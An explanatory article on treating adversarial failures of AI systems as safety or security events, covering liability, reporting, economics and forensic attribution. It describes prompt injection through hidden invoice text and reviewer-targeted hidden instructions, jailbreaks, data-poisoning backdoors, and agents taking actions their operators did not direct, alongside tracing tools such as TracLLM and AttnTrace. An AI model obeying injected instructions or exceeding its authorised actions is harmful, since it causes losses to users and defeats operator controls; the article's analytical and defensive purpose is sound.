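# Treating adversarial failures of AI systems as safety events or security events: regulation, reporting and compensation

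## Safety events, security events and adversarial failures

An adversarial failure is a harmful or wrong action by an AI system that someone deliberately causes through a specially designed input or piece of training data. Stickers on a road sign can make a vehicle's camera software mistake it for a different sign. Text hidden in an invoice can make an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a bank account) send money to a stranger. Both examples involve a malfunction and an attack. Product and transport regulators have reason to take an interest because they deal with machines that hurt people, as do police forces and cybersecurity agencies because they deal with attackers.

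A safety event is one that people handle on the basis that a system failed and did harm, or could have done harm, whatever the cause. A security event is one that they handle as an attacker's act against a system. Both terms describe how people handle an event, while "adversarial failure" describes what happened, so the term still applies if nobody ever discovers the attack. The law tends to treat an adversarial failure as a security matter if the available evidence points to an attacker, and as a safety matter if the evidence shows only the failure.

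### What the two words mean

Engineers have a rule of thumb that safety protects people from the system and security protects the system from attackers. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Safety & Security* (2012) reported that Tony Bull of Notitia Salu told a London conference much the same thing, defining security as protecting the system from the environment and safety as protecting the environment from the system.

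ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that write technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. Neither definition mentions a cause. A broken wrist is plainly harm in this sense. Money lost through a bank transfer to the wrong person fits less clearly, but it should count as harm when the question is who should compensate whom. Drafters must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Safety engineers therefore already plan for people who misuse a product. It is doubtful whether the phrase covers someone who puts stickers on a sign to fool a passing robot, since that person is not using the robot.

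Definitions of security centre on an adversary. One entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as "protection against intentional subversion or forced failure". Aviation regulators define both safety and security. In the *Terminology* of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, safety is the state in which aviation risks are reduced to an acceptable level and kept there, while security means safeguarding aviation against "acts of unlawful interference". Safety specialists look for hazards, which are conditions or objects that could contribute to an accident, while security specialists look for threats, which consist of a perpetrator's capability and intent. An icy runway is a hazard but not a threat in this sense, because it has no intent.

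The line between safety and security is less firm than these pairs suggest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says in its 2022 glossary that there is "not an exact distinction" between the words. It generally uses "security" for intentional actions and "safety" for harmful consequences from radiation "whatever the cause", so a release of radiation after sabotage is a matter of both. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, treats security as a subgroup of safety with the added difficulty of malicious actors. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) instead separates the two by intent, but it also describes an event that is both, in which an attacker hijacks a driverless car (a security breach) and the car crashes (a safety failure). *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from the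 power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications industries and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Many languages have one word for both, according to a note in Electropedia's entry *safety* (2013).

Governments also choose between the words for political reasons. On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release, gave the reason as a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Yet Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said in the same release that its work "won't change". Ten days later a ministerial statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces,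 cited a warning that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors. The renamed institute was to deal with risks from the models too, which are a safety concern on any of the definitions above.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute criticised the transition and interpreted the UK institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national-security uses of AI. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, but disagreed about what AI safety means. Some counted attempts to get past a model's safeguards as a safety issue, although such attempts are attacks.

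### Four ways to make an AI system fail

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines the standard terms. Four of them matter most here.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it or misbehaves. A person may not notice the alteration, or may mistake it for dirt. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made software classify stop signs as speed limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the opposite lane.

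*Data poisoning* happens earlier, while the developer is training the model. The attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to teach the model a mistake. In one variety, the backdoor, the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. Months may pass between the attack and the failure, and the company affected may have had no dealings with the attacker or the data.

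In a *prompt injection* attack, the attacker only has to put instructions where an AI system will read them, such as in a web page or email. The model receives that text together with the developer's instructions and the user's request, and may follow it as if the user had written it. The user has done nothing wrong and may see nothing unusual.

In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is a user who gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The legal idea of an intruder fits this attacker poorly, because the user often has a valid account and is entering prompts, as the service invites customers to do.

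Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. That boundary is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but an outside observer of a failure has to work out whether an adversary was involved. The OECD post lists incidents of both kinds. In one, which it classifies as accidental, a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. The fine would have looked the same if someone had printed the shirt to fool cameras. In another, which the post classifies as intentional, an AI trading agent transferred 55.5 ETH, a cryptocurrency, allegedly after someone entered fraudulent prompts through its control panel.

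Developers cannot simply fix these vulnerabilities. When NIST announced an earlier edition of the catalogue, it said that no foolproof defence exists. The draft of the next edition, which NIST (2026) opened for comment in November, focuses on attacks against agents, which are systems that can take actions such as making payments, sending messages and deleting files.

### Two cases in three versions

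Two invented cases make the legal consequences easier to follow.

In the payment case, a furniture workshop uses an AI purchasing agent to read and pay suppliers' invoices. The software company that built the agent is the developer, and the workshop, which puts it to use, is the deployer. The agent pays 4,000 euros to an account that does not belong to the supplier, which still expects to be paid.

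In the robot case, a delivery company runs small robots on city pavements. The company is the deployer, and the robots' manufacturer is the developer. At a crossing, a robot misreads a sign that has marks on it, drives on when it should have waited, and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The pedestrian has no contract with either company.

The loss in each case stays the same throughout. Only what investigators can establish about its origin varies.

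| Version | Payment case | Robot case |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacker | The invoice file contains hidden text with a different account number. Police trace the account to a person who admits writing the text. | Street-camera footage shows a person putting stickers on the sign. The person admits designing them to fool delivery robots. |
| Unknown attacker | The file contains the same hidden text. The account holder used a false name, the money has gone, and nobody can say who altered the file. | The stickers carry an odd pattern, and in tests it makes the robot misread the sign again and again. No camera covered the crossing and no witness comes forward. |
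| No tampering found | The invoice looks normal. The agent also opened several web pages that day, and the workshop has no copies of them. | The sign has rust on it and the remains of a concert poster. Investigators see no design in the marks, and nobody has examined the training data. |

Attribution means establishing that an attack took place and who carried it out. Investigators have done both when the attacker is known, but when the attacker is unknown they have only good evidence of an attack. The last row, "no tampering found", is the hardest to interpret because the agent may have made an ordinary mistake, or one of those web pages may have contained an instruction that has since disappeared. The workshop has lost 4,000 euros either way, and it may not be worth spending that much again on an expert to find out which happened.

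### Who must be told, who must fix the system, who pays

Each version raises the same three practical questions.

One question is who must be told. Candidates include the police, a product-safety or transport regulator, a cybersecurity agency, the bank, and other customers who run the same agent or robot. The question also arises for near misses, which cause no harm but easily could have. For example, the bank might notice that the payee's name does not match and block the transfer, or the robot might stop just short of the pedestrian.

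Another question is who must fix the system, and what counts as fixing it. The city can clean the sign. The delivery company can route its robots away from the crossing, and the manufacturer can change the software so that one misread sign no longer sends a robot into someone's path. ISO/IEC guidance for standards committees ranks safer design first among such measures, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Convicting the person who put the stickers on the sign is not one of the ranked measures, and it would leave every other robot of the same model just as easy to fool.

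The last question is who pays for the loss. The attacker should, but may be unknown, abroad or unable to pay. The victim then bears the loss unless the developer, the deployer, a bank, an insurer or a public fund has to cover it.

The answers depend heavily on how laws, contracts and forms are worded. An attacker condition requires someone to show that a malicious or unauthorised actor was involved before a rule applies. An insurance policy that covers only losses from "unauthorised access by a third party" contains one. The workshop meets this condition if the police have found the fraudster, can expect a dispute if the attacker is unknown, and probably recovers nothing if there is no sign of tampering. A cause-neutral rule applies when the failure or harm occurs, whatever the cause. A duty to report every injury involving a delivery robot would be cause-neutral, even if the reporting form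 had a box for suspected interference, as long as "don't know" was an acceptable answer.

Terms that depend on whether there was an attack can work for or against the same party. The workshop wants to prove an attack because proof triggers the insurance cover. A robot manufacturer whose contract with the delivery company excludes liability for sabotage also wants to prove one. That proof would bar the delivery company's claim for its losses from the accident, so the delivery company would prefer that the question not arise.

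A rule can also require the absence of an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from three US agencies, which now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any adversarial source directed, and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines partly by harm done "without lawful authority". A footnote classes actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. The workshop's payment could therefore count as a control incident if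 the agent went wrong on its own, but not if hidden text had directed it. If no tampering were found, the workshop would have to guess which had happened. In early November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions under the single heading of incidents.

Who pays depends largely on whether the claim is in negligence or strict liability. In negligence, the pedestrian must prove that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. That means showing what a careful manufacturer would have done, such as testing the robot on dirty and defaced signs, and that this manufacturer did not do it. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The pedestrian must still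 prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and the manufacturer can reply that no product has to withstand sabotage.

An attacker can complicate a claim of either kind. If a third party's conduct comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm, lawyers call it an intervening act, and it may relieve the defendant of liability. Putting stickers on the sign could well be such an act. Rust involves no third party, so the manufacturer's position may be weaker when nobody has tampered with the sign. In the payment case, the contract between the workshop and the software company may determine who bears the 4,000 euros before a court considers any of these doctrines.

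## Arguments for and against asking who caused a failure

An attack can relieve a manufacturer of liability only if somebody asks whether an attack occurred. Engineers disagree about whether asking who caused a failure helps to prevent harm. Separately, economists doubt that the question is useful because the person responsible often cannot be found or has no money.

### Starting from the loss or from the attacker

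One school of safety engineering, which draws on systems theory, waits as long as possible before asking who caused a failure. Its followers first decide which losses are unacceptable, then work out which system states could lead to them, and only then consider what might cause those states, including hostile acts. They often cite Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. A centrifuge breaks if it spins too fast. The control system may command a dangerous increase in speed because a sensor has failed or because an attacker is feeding it false readings, and a mechanical limiter prevents the damage in either case. It makes sense to start with the system because designers know it far better than they know their attackers.

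The idea applies well to the robot and payment cases. A robot that brakes whenever a person is in its path will avoid hitting a pedestrian, whether stickers or rust caused it to misread the sign. A purchasing agent that holds the first payment to any new account until someone confirms it will stop the transfer, whether it followed hidden instructions or misread a digit. The idea is harder to apply to jailbreaks because, if a user extracts instructions for making a weapon, the text itself is dangerous and the developer has no later step at which to add a limiter.

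Some safety measures also fail against an opponent. Lin and colleagues, who separate safety from security by intent, give the example of a checksum, a short number that a sender computes from a message so that the recipient can detect accidental corruption. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum, but cannot forge a message authentication code, because that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two fields need different tools. But the authentication code also detects accidental corruption, so a sender who plans for an attacker has covered both cases.

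Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, want organisations to pursue safety and security as distinct aims, because people who merge them tend to forget one. They searched a technical report on a large language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. This word count is weaker evidence than their example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, yet in 2014 it had to issue guidance to get them to consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on this in 2022. A general duty to manage risk therefore does not ensure that people look for every cause of failure. Qi and colleagues also warn that an organisation preoccupied with determined attackers may neglect cheap measures that would prevent accidents, because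 those attackers could bypass them.

The OECD post *When it comes to AI incidents* treats security as a part of safety and is mostly about data. It lists what a security team needs beyond an account of the harm: how easily others could repeat the deception, how many people know about it, and which other products share the vulnerable component. Most people who report an incident could not supply this information and should not have to. The post also points out that serious harm can occur without an attacker, as when someone dies from eating contaminated lettuce.

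None of these writers wants to ignore attackers, and much of their disagreement goes away if one separates the question of whether somebody could cause a failure at will from the question of who, if anyone, did. Engineers can often answer the first by testing the system, but the second may have no answer. After the sticker tests in the robot case with an unknown attacker, the manufacturer's engineers know that they have to change the software, and the attacker's identity would not help them do it.

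Intent can be hard to classify even when everyone knows who supplied the input. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who feed a chatbot strange inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and sometimes get harmful behaviour. Under an attacker condition, somebody would have to decide whether such users count as malicious.

### What an attacker does to the odds

The best argument for a separate security track builds on Qi and colleagues' observation that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the trigger. Suppose the purchasing agent sends money to the wrong account on one invoice in a million, and its users together process 100,000 invoices a day. That gives an average of 0.1 failures a day and, at 4,000 euros each, an average loss of 400 euros a day. Now suppose a fraudster finds one of the failing inputs and puts it into 50 invoices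 a day. All 50 succeed, and the loss is 200,000 euros a day, although the agent is exactly as reliable on ordinary invoices as before.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem, because someone who tried 100,000 randomly chosen invoices before release would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Lowering the average failure rate also does little to prevent fraud. If the developer eliminates nine-tenths of the failing inputs, accidental failures drop to one every hundred days, but a fraudster whose input still works can keep using it, and one whose input no longer works will look for another.

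To reduce accidents, engineers choose the design with the lowest average loss over ordinary inputs, whereas to resist attacks they choose the one that minimizes the largest loss an adversary can cause. Past accidents are a fair guide to the average loss if conditions stay the same, but a poor guide to the largest loss, because the adversary is looking for inputs that nobody has tried yet.

A regulator who prioritizes problems by how often they have happened could therefore rank the purchasing agent's failure last until the fraudster starts exploiting it. This is a serious objection to handling adversarial failures by accident statistics alone, but it does not support an attacker condition. The regulator needs to know that the failure is repeatable, and can learn that from the first accidental case if someone keeps the invoice and runs it through the agent again.

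Menon and Vidalis give another reason for separate rules. Accidents are usually visible at once, while a security breach can continue for a long time without anyone noticing. Lawmakers therefore emphasise prevention in safety, and detection and forensics in security. Data poisoning fits this description, since a rule that applies only after an injury comes too late to find a backdoor. This is a good argument for security duties before any harm occurs, but it has less force once someone has been injured.

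### When publicity helps the attacker

Safety investigators like to publish their findings so that other operators can avoid the same accident. After an adversarial failure, the findings may also show others how to repeat the attack. If a regulator published the text that redirected the workshop's payment, anyone who read it could paste it into an invoice.

*When it comes to AI incidents* describes how cybersecurity specialists try to decide when to disclose a vulnerability. If attackers already know about it, publicity does little harm and helps defenders. If very few people know, specialists prefer to keep it secret until developers have repaired the affected systems. Governments have made similar judgements about nuclear weapons. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it more feasible to share safety technology with other countries than security techniques, which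 could reveal weaknesses in its own systems.

Secrecy works less well for AI in some respects. It is meant to last until the flaw is repaired, but a developer may be able to block one wording of a prompt injection without stopping the next. Meanwhile, other workshops keep using the agent without knowing that they should check new account numbers by hand. A sticker on a public street can't be kept secret at all, because anyone passing can see it.

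The case for secrecy also depends little on intent. Suppose rust on a sign happens to form a pattern that makes the robots drive on. A sharp photograph of that sign is as useful to a vandal as a photograph of the stickers. For both accidents and attacks, the sensible test is whether a stranger could reuse the input. An authority could describe the harm and the precaution publicly while withholding the working input, though rules would have to settle who should hold it and for how long.

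### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study accident law care less about who started the events that led to an accident than about who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) makes this party, the "cheapest cost avoider", central to its test for strict liability. In adversarial failures, the cheapest cost avoider is often someone other than the attacker.

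Suppose that one manufacturer's robots cause 200,000 euros of harm a year by misreading signs. A software change costing 60,000 euros a year would prevent nine-tenths of it. Delivery companies could prevent the same amount by changing their routes, for 150,000 euros, and the police could prevent very little however much they spent. If the manufacturer has to pay for all the harm, it will make the change, because it spends 60,000 euros to save 180,000. But if it is excused whenever there was an attack, and attacks account for three-quarters of the harm, it pays for only 50,000 euros of harm a year. The software change would then save it 45,000 euros, less than the change costs, so it will not make the change. The robots will keep hitting people, both where signs are rusty and where attackers have put stickers on them.

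Victims cannot rely on suing attackers for compensation. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court, from the "judgment proof" defendant, who cannot pay. An account holder who uses a false name is a disappearing defendant, while a fraudster who confesses after spending the money is judgment proof.

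Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how a lack of assets weakens the incentive to take care. A person with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 just like one that creates a liability of $30,000. In the model, taking care costs x and reduces the probability p(x) of a loss L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, an uninsured, risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care. An injurer with very few assets takes none. The model is about accidents, but the threat of damages should be no better at deterring a fraudster who has no assets.

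One of Shavell's remedies is to make another party liable as well, provided that party has assets at stake and can control the injurer's actions. A robot manufacturer cannot control a stranger who uses stickers to make its robots fail. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, require only that the other party can reduce the damage. They argue that people who write computer viruses are almost impossible to trace and usually cannot pay, whereas internet providers control the point at which viruses enter the network. By that reasoning, a manufacturer that can make its robots brake for pedestrians is a suitable defendant even though it cannot stop vandals.

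*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports, with caveats, a growing consensus among scholars that AI developers, rather than users or operators, are the cheapest avoiders, but it does not argue the point. The cheapest avoider probably varies from case to case. In the payment case, the bank might do better than the software company just by comparing the payee's name with the account number. A small developer may also be unable to pay, in which case Shavell's problem arises again, this time with the developer. Compulsory insurance solves it if insurers can observe how careful the developer is and charge accordingly. If they cannot, Shavell found, compulsory insurance may leave the developer less careful than before.

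### Over-deterrence, careless users and criminals

Making developers pay for attacks could drive useful products off the market. Shavell has similar doubts about product liability. As Hylton (2013) notes, Polinsky and Shavell did a cost-benefit analysis in 2010 and found the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, and Goldberg and Zipursky published a reply the same year. Critics of liability for internet providers argued that a liable provider would cut off risky subscribers because it earns little from them, even though other people benefit from having those subscribers online.

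Lichtman and Posner replied that many businesses benefit people who do not pay them. A restaurant brings trade to its neighbours, but nobody proposes suspending the health code for that reason. If society wants more of a product, it can subsidise the product. This is a good answer for restaurants, but their owners do not face opponents looking for ways to poison the guests. In the earlier example, the daily loss rose from 400 to 200,000 euros because one person decided to exploit the purchasing agent. A developer cannot easily budget for that, and a small one might not survive it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm by AI systems, also acknowledges that wider liability could slow innovation by small and medium-sized firms. The objection supports caps or shared insurance more clearly than an exemption for attacks.

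Users might become careless if someone else always paid. The workshop, for example, could stop reading its invoices. Lichtman and Posner answer that drivers remain liable to pedestrians even though pedestrians can look before they cross, and that courts adjust what drivers owe if the pedestrian was careless. That approach relies on people judging users fairly. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), about a third of the participants put some blame on the AI system in at least one scenario. An AI system cannot pay damages, and in 73% of the responses that blamed it, some of this blame ended up with the victim or the user. The figure was 27% after proportional rescaling. A reduction for carelessness could therefore cost users money for what jurors saw as the AI system's mistake.

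Dishonest users are a more awkward problem. The owner of the workshop could write the hidden text, send the money to a friend and claim 4,000 euros from the software company. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot and then complains about its answer has also caused the failure. Whoever handles the claim therefore has to ask whether the claimant caused it. That is much easier than identifying an unknown attacker, and it need not delay payment to a pedestrian who was clearly only crossing the road.

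The remaining worry is that compensating victims before anyone finds the criminal will make crime easier. A workshop that has its money back may not bother to preserve the invoice file or call the police. But the company that paid then has a reason to pursue the fraudster, and usually has better records. Lichtman and Posner expected liable internet providers to help identify virus writers. Criminal law also remains available whatever the compensation rule. Shavell points out that the threat of prison can deter people who have no assets, although punishment is expensive for society. The threat can only deter people who think they might be caught, so it still depends on attribution.

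### The NIST proof and the meaning of a defect

A successful attack is weaker evidence of poor work if developers cannot remove every weakness. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof, by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, that they cannot do so with a fixed set of guardrails, meaning the rules, filters and monitoring that keep a model from doing what its developer forbids. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out the argument for attacks through text prompts, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026.

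Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that concerns the length of computer programs. The argument runs as follows.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless sentence in front of it and get a longer one.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each produces at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts it is true that no program of n bits or fewer produces them.
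3. Suppose that a reliable checker could verify this statement for even one such prompt. Then someone could write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. That search program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever n is, and writing down n itself takes only about log₂ n bits, or 30 bits if n is a billion. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits. It would then produce a prompt that no program so short can produce, which is a contradiction.

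The checker can therefore never verify the statement for such an n, although it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. The argument assumes that the guardrails are finite and fixed and that everything the system does is computation. Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so a developer could in principle list them all. Vassilev gives a second version of the argument for that case, and notes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every prompt within the limit.

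However, the statement that the checker cannot verify is about program length, whereas Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompt will get past any guardrails. That does not follow from the theorem alone. The theorem would also hold for a useless filter that blocked every prompt, and nobody could get past that filter. The conclusion needs a further premise, presumably that the system must also accept useful requests. (*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) concerns a related limit, on approving everything that is safe.) Experiments support the practical conclusion better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites some from 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

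In NIST's announcement, Vassilev advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails with what they find, and limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. The proof contains no method for finding a working prompt, so each update can still make the attacker's task harder.

A product can't be called defective just because somebody can make it fail, since every language model would then be defective and the word would no longer separate good products from bad ones. But a developer can hardly claim that a successful prompt injection was unforeseeable when NIST has told the industry to expect it. A better test is what the product could do once its guardrails had failed. An agent that can send any sum to any account does badly on this test. It would do better if it held the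 first payment to each new account for confirmation, because it might then obey an injected instruction without losing any money.

Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a developer could also point, in its defense, to the lack of any settled best practice against such attacks. They added that an attack might break the causal link between the developer and the harm, which is for courts to decide. NIST's advice is a start on a best practice, but it is not binding and leaves open how much searching and updating is enough.

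## Experiments on telling an attack from an ordinary error

An insurance policy or law that requires an attacker helps the victim only if someone can show that an attack took place. Suppose the software company gives an investigator the workshop's purchasing agent and all its logs. The investigator might establish that the input was abnormal, that someone designed it to cause harm, or who designed it. People easily confuse these three findings, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

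A supplier that has changed banks may write "please use our new account number" on an invoice, which is a normal, honest request. A fraudster can write the same sentence, and the investigator may have to find out who owns the account to tell the two apart. White text on a white background is abnormal, but it may be left over from a template. Even a hidden instruction for an AI agent to pay a stranger does not identify its author, because anyone who handled the file could have added it.

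### Adversarial examples and random noise

Tiny alterations can fool an image classifier, which at first surprised many researchers. In 2018 several groups, including Gilmer and colleagues in *Adversarial Spheres*, proved for simple artificial data that a model's ordinary error rate limits how well it can resist small alterations. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, then compared two kinds of error in classifiers of real pictures: those caused by random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in the dark, and those that a deliberate search can find.

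The reasoning is geometric. A picture is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 3,072 dimensions. Some regions of this space contain the points that the model gets wrong. Suppose that such a region has a flat boundary, and that noise with standard deviation σ in each number lands in it with probability μ. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

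d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of the noisy pictures wrong, d is about 0.23. The noise itself moves the picture much further, by about σ√3072, or 5.54, because it changes every number a little. Someone who can choose the direction of the change therefore needs less than a twentieth of the distance.

The formula assumes flat boundaries, which real classifiers do not have, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real classifiers depart from it. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then used a search algorithm to look for the nearest error. Most pictures came close to the prediction. For one picture of a panda, the model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A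 search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, so the formula can be well off for a single picture. In the cross-sections they drew, the error from noise and the error from the search lay in the same region and differed only in that the search error was closer to the original picture.

A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence of an attack, since chance and an attacker can cause the same errors. The size of the alteration is better evidence. In the example with the flat boundary, random noise as small as the attacker's alteration would almost never cause an error. But an investigator needs the unaltered picture to measure the alteration, and the robot's camera recorded the sign only as it was that day. Innocent changes are also not always random. A model tested by Ford and colleagues was 57% accurate on very noisy pictures but only 10% accurate on compressed files of the same pictures, although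 a person could hardly see the difference and nobody had designed the compression to fool the model.

Kindermans and Staats (2022) later found a difference between the two kinds of error. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, they used an artificial visual task for which they knew the true boundary between the classes. With training that approximated unlimited data, ordinary errors mostly lay near that boundary, on pictures that people also find harder. Adversarial examples existed almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only realistic inputs, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the rest resembled ordinary errors. An obvious mistake on an easy picture may therefore hint at an attack, but an attacker who uses realistic inputs can cause a failure that looks like an ordinary error. A single artificial task is also weak evidence for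 a legal presumption about street signs.

The rarity of accidental failures can also mislead investigators, because they examine only the failures. Suppose accidental marks fool the delivery robots on one marked sign in a million, and the robots pass ten million marked signs a year. If vandals cause two failures in addition to the ten accidental ones, five-sixths of the failures are accidents, however unlikely each one looks. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need evidence about the marks themselves, such as cut edges or the same pattern on another sign.

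### Finding the text behind a wrong answer

An investigator can try to find out which part of a language model's input led to its output. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) did this with software that adds and removes groups of passages and measures how the probability of the wrong answer changes. The software discards the groups that affect this probability least, splits the rest and repeats until five passages are left.

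The TracLLM researchers planted five copies of an instruction to give a wrong answer in each of 300 documents, 100 from each of three collections with average lengths of more than 10,000 words. Between 94% and 98% of the passages that TracLLM returned contained some of the planted text (its precision), and it found between 77% and 84% of all such passages (its recall). The researchers also planted five false texts per question in databases of millions of texts, where precision and recall ranged from 78% to 89%.

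With a single planted text instead of five, TracLLM's recall on the documents was 93% but its precision was only 24%. It always returns five passages, so about three-quarters of those it returned were innocent. It would also return five passages for an ordinary mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest using it on one such mistake, in which Google's AI search summaries advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce because the model drew on a joke from Reddit. The joke caused the bad advice, but its writer had not attacked the system.

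*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead used a model's attention weights, internal numbers that indicate how much each word of the input influences the output. On the planted false texts, precision and recall rose to between 89% and 96%. Tracing took less than a minute on average, compared with up to eleven minutes for TracLLM. A small open model also traced answers from GPT-5 with 92% recall, so investigators can use the method without access to the original model if the developer will not cooperate.

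Neither method shows by itself that an influential passage is abnormal. To test for that, AttnTrace added DataSentinel, a program that detects injected instructions. When given whole long documents, DataSentinel wrongly flagged every clean one. When given only the three most influential passages, it flagged 6% of the clean documents but now missed up to 21% of the attacks.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 6%, a large share of the claims a detector flags can be ordinary errors. Suppose that an insurer receives 1,000 claims for wrong payments, of which 100 result from prompt injection. A detector that misses a fifth of the attacks would flag 80 of them and 54 ordinary errors, so four in ten flagged claims would involve no attack. The true proportion could be higher, because the researchers measured false alarms on clean documents in general, and a document that has confused an agent is more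 likely to contain something odd.

Attackers may try to hide their traces. According to a theorem by the TracLLM researchers, if the wrong answer appears exactly when the planted text is present, the method must find that text, so text that works is hard to hide. They tried 13 attacks, but none was designed to evade TracLLM. They also showed that a simpler method, asking GPT-4o to cite the passages behind its answers, fails easily. Between 77% and 88% of its citations for planted false texts were correct, but the figure fell to between 37% and 55% after the researchers added a request not to cite those texts.

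AttnTrace had a harder test, in which the researchers optimised planted texts to change the answer while attracting as little attention as possible. It still found every planted text in the attacks that succeeded. When the researchers split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through a document, recall was between 77% and 87%. These are good results, but the same researchers built the tool and designed the attacks, and an outsider with more time might evade it more often.

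Sometimes the wording of a passage shows its purpose. The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. In one such paper, of 18,350 words, AttnTrace found the instruction in 36 seconds. The instruction was to give a positive review, so it was plainly meant to influence an AI reviewer. The author list narrows down who wrote it but does not show which author did. An author could still claim that the text was meant to catch reviewers who rely on AI.

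### Tracing what an agent did

An agent's failure may begin many steps before anyone notices it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that ordinary software often stops with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent can make a bad decision early and keep going.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a suspicious action, such as the deletion of a file. It works out what the user's request permits, marks actions that go beyond it, and traces the chain back to the web page or email that introduced the instruction. The researchers tested it on logs of successful prompt injections mixed with 9,000 tool calls from normal work. It located the point of entry in 94% of cases, and its reconstructed chains were also about 94% precise. They assume that the attacker cannot alter the logs, so the figures do not cover attackers who can. An agent that pays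 the wrong account by mistake also goes beyond the user's request, so evidence of an attack has to come from the text at the start of the chain.

Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, come closer to the investigator's problem. In their main example, a research application produces a report with false information, and an analyst considers three explanations: the model made it up, someone manipulated the web pages it read, or someone poisoned its knowledge base. The logs rule out the first two but do not show which of 1,518 possible places in the program the poisoned text entered. Their tool, Origin, found the correct place in each of eight incidents across five applications. All eight were attacks, but a similar search could lead to an outdated document that nobody had planted. Origin also covers only applications in which programmers have fixed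 the order of the steps, which excludes agents that choose their own next step.

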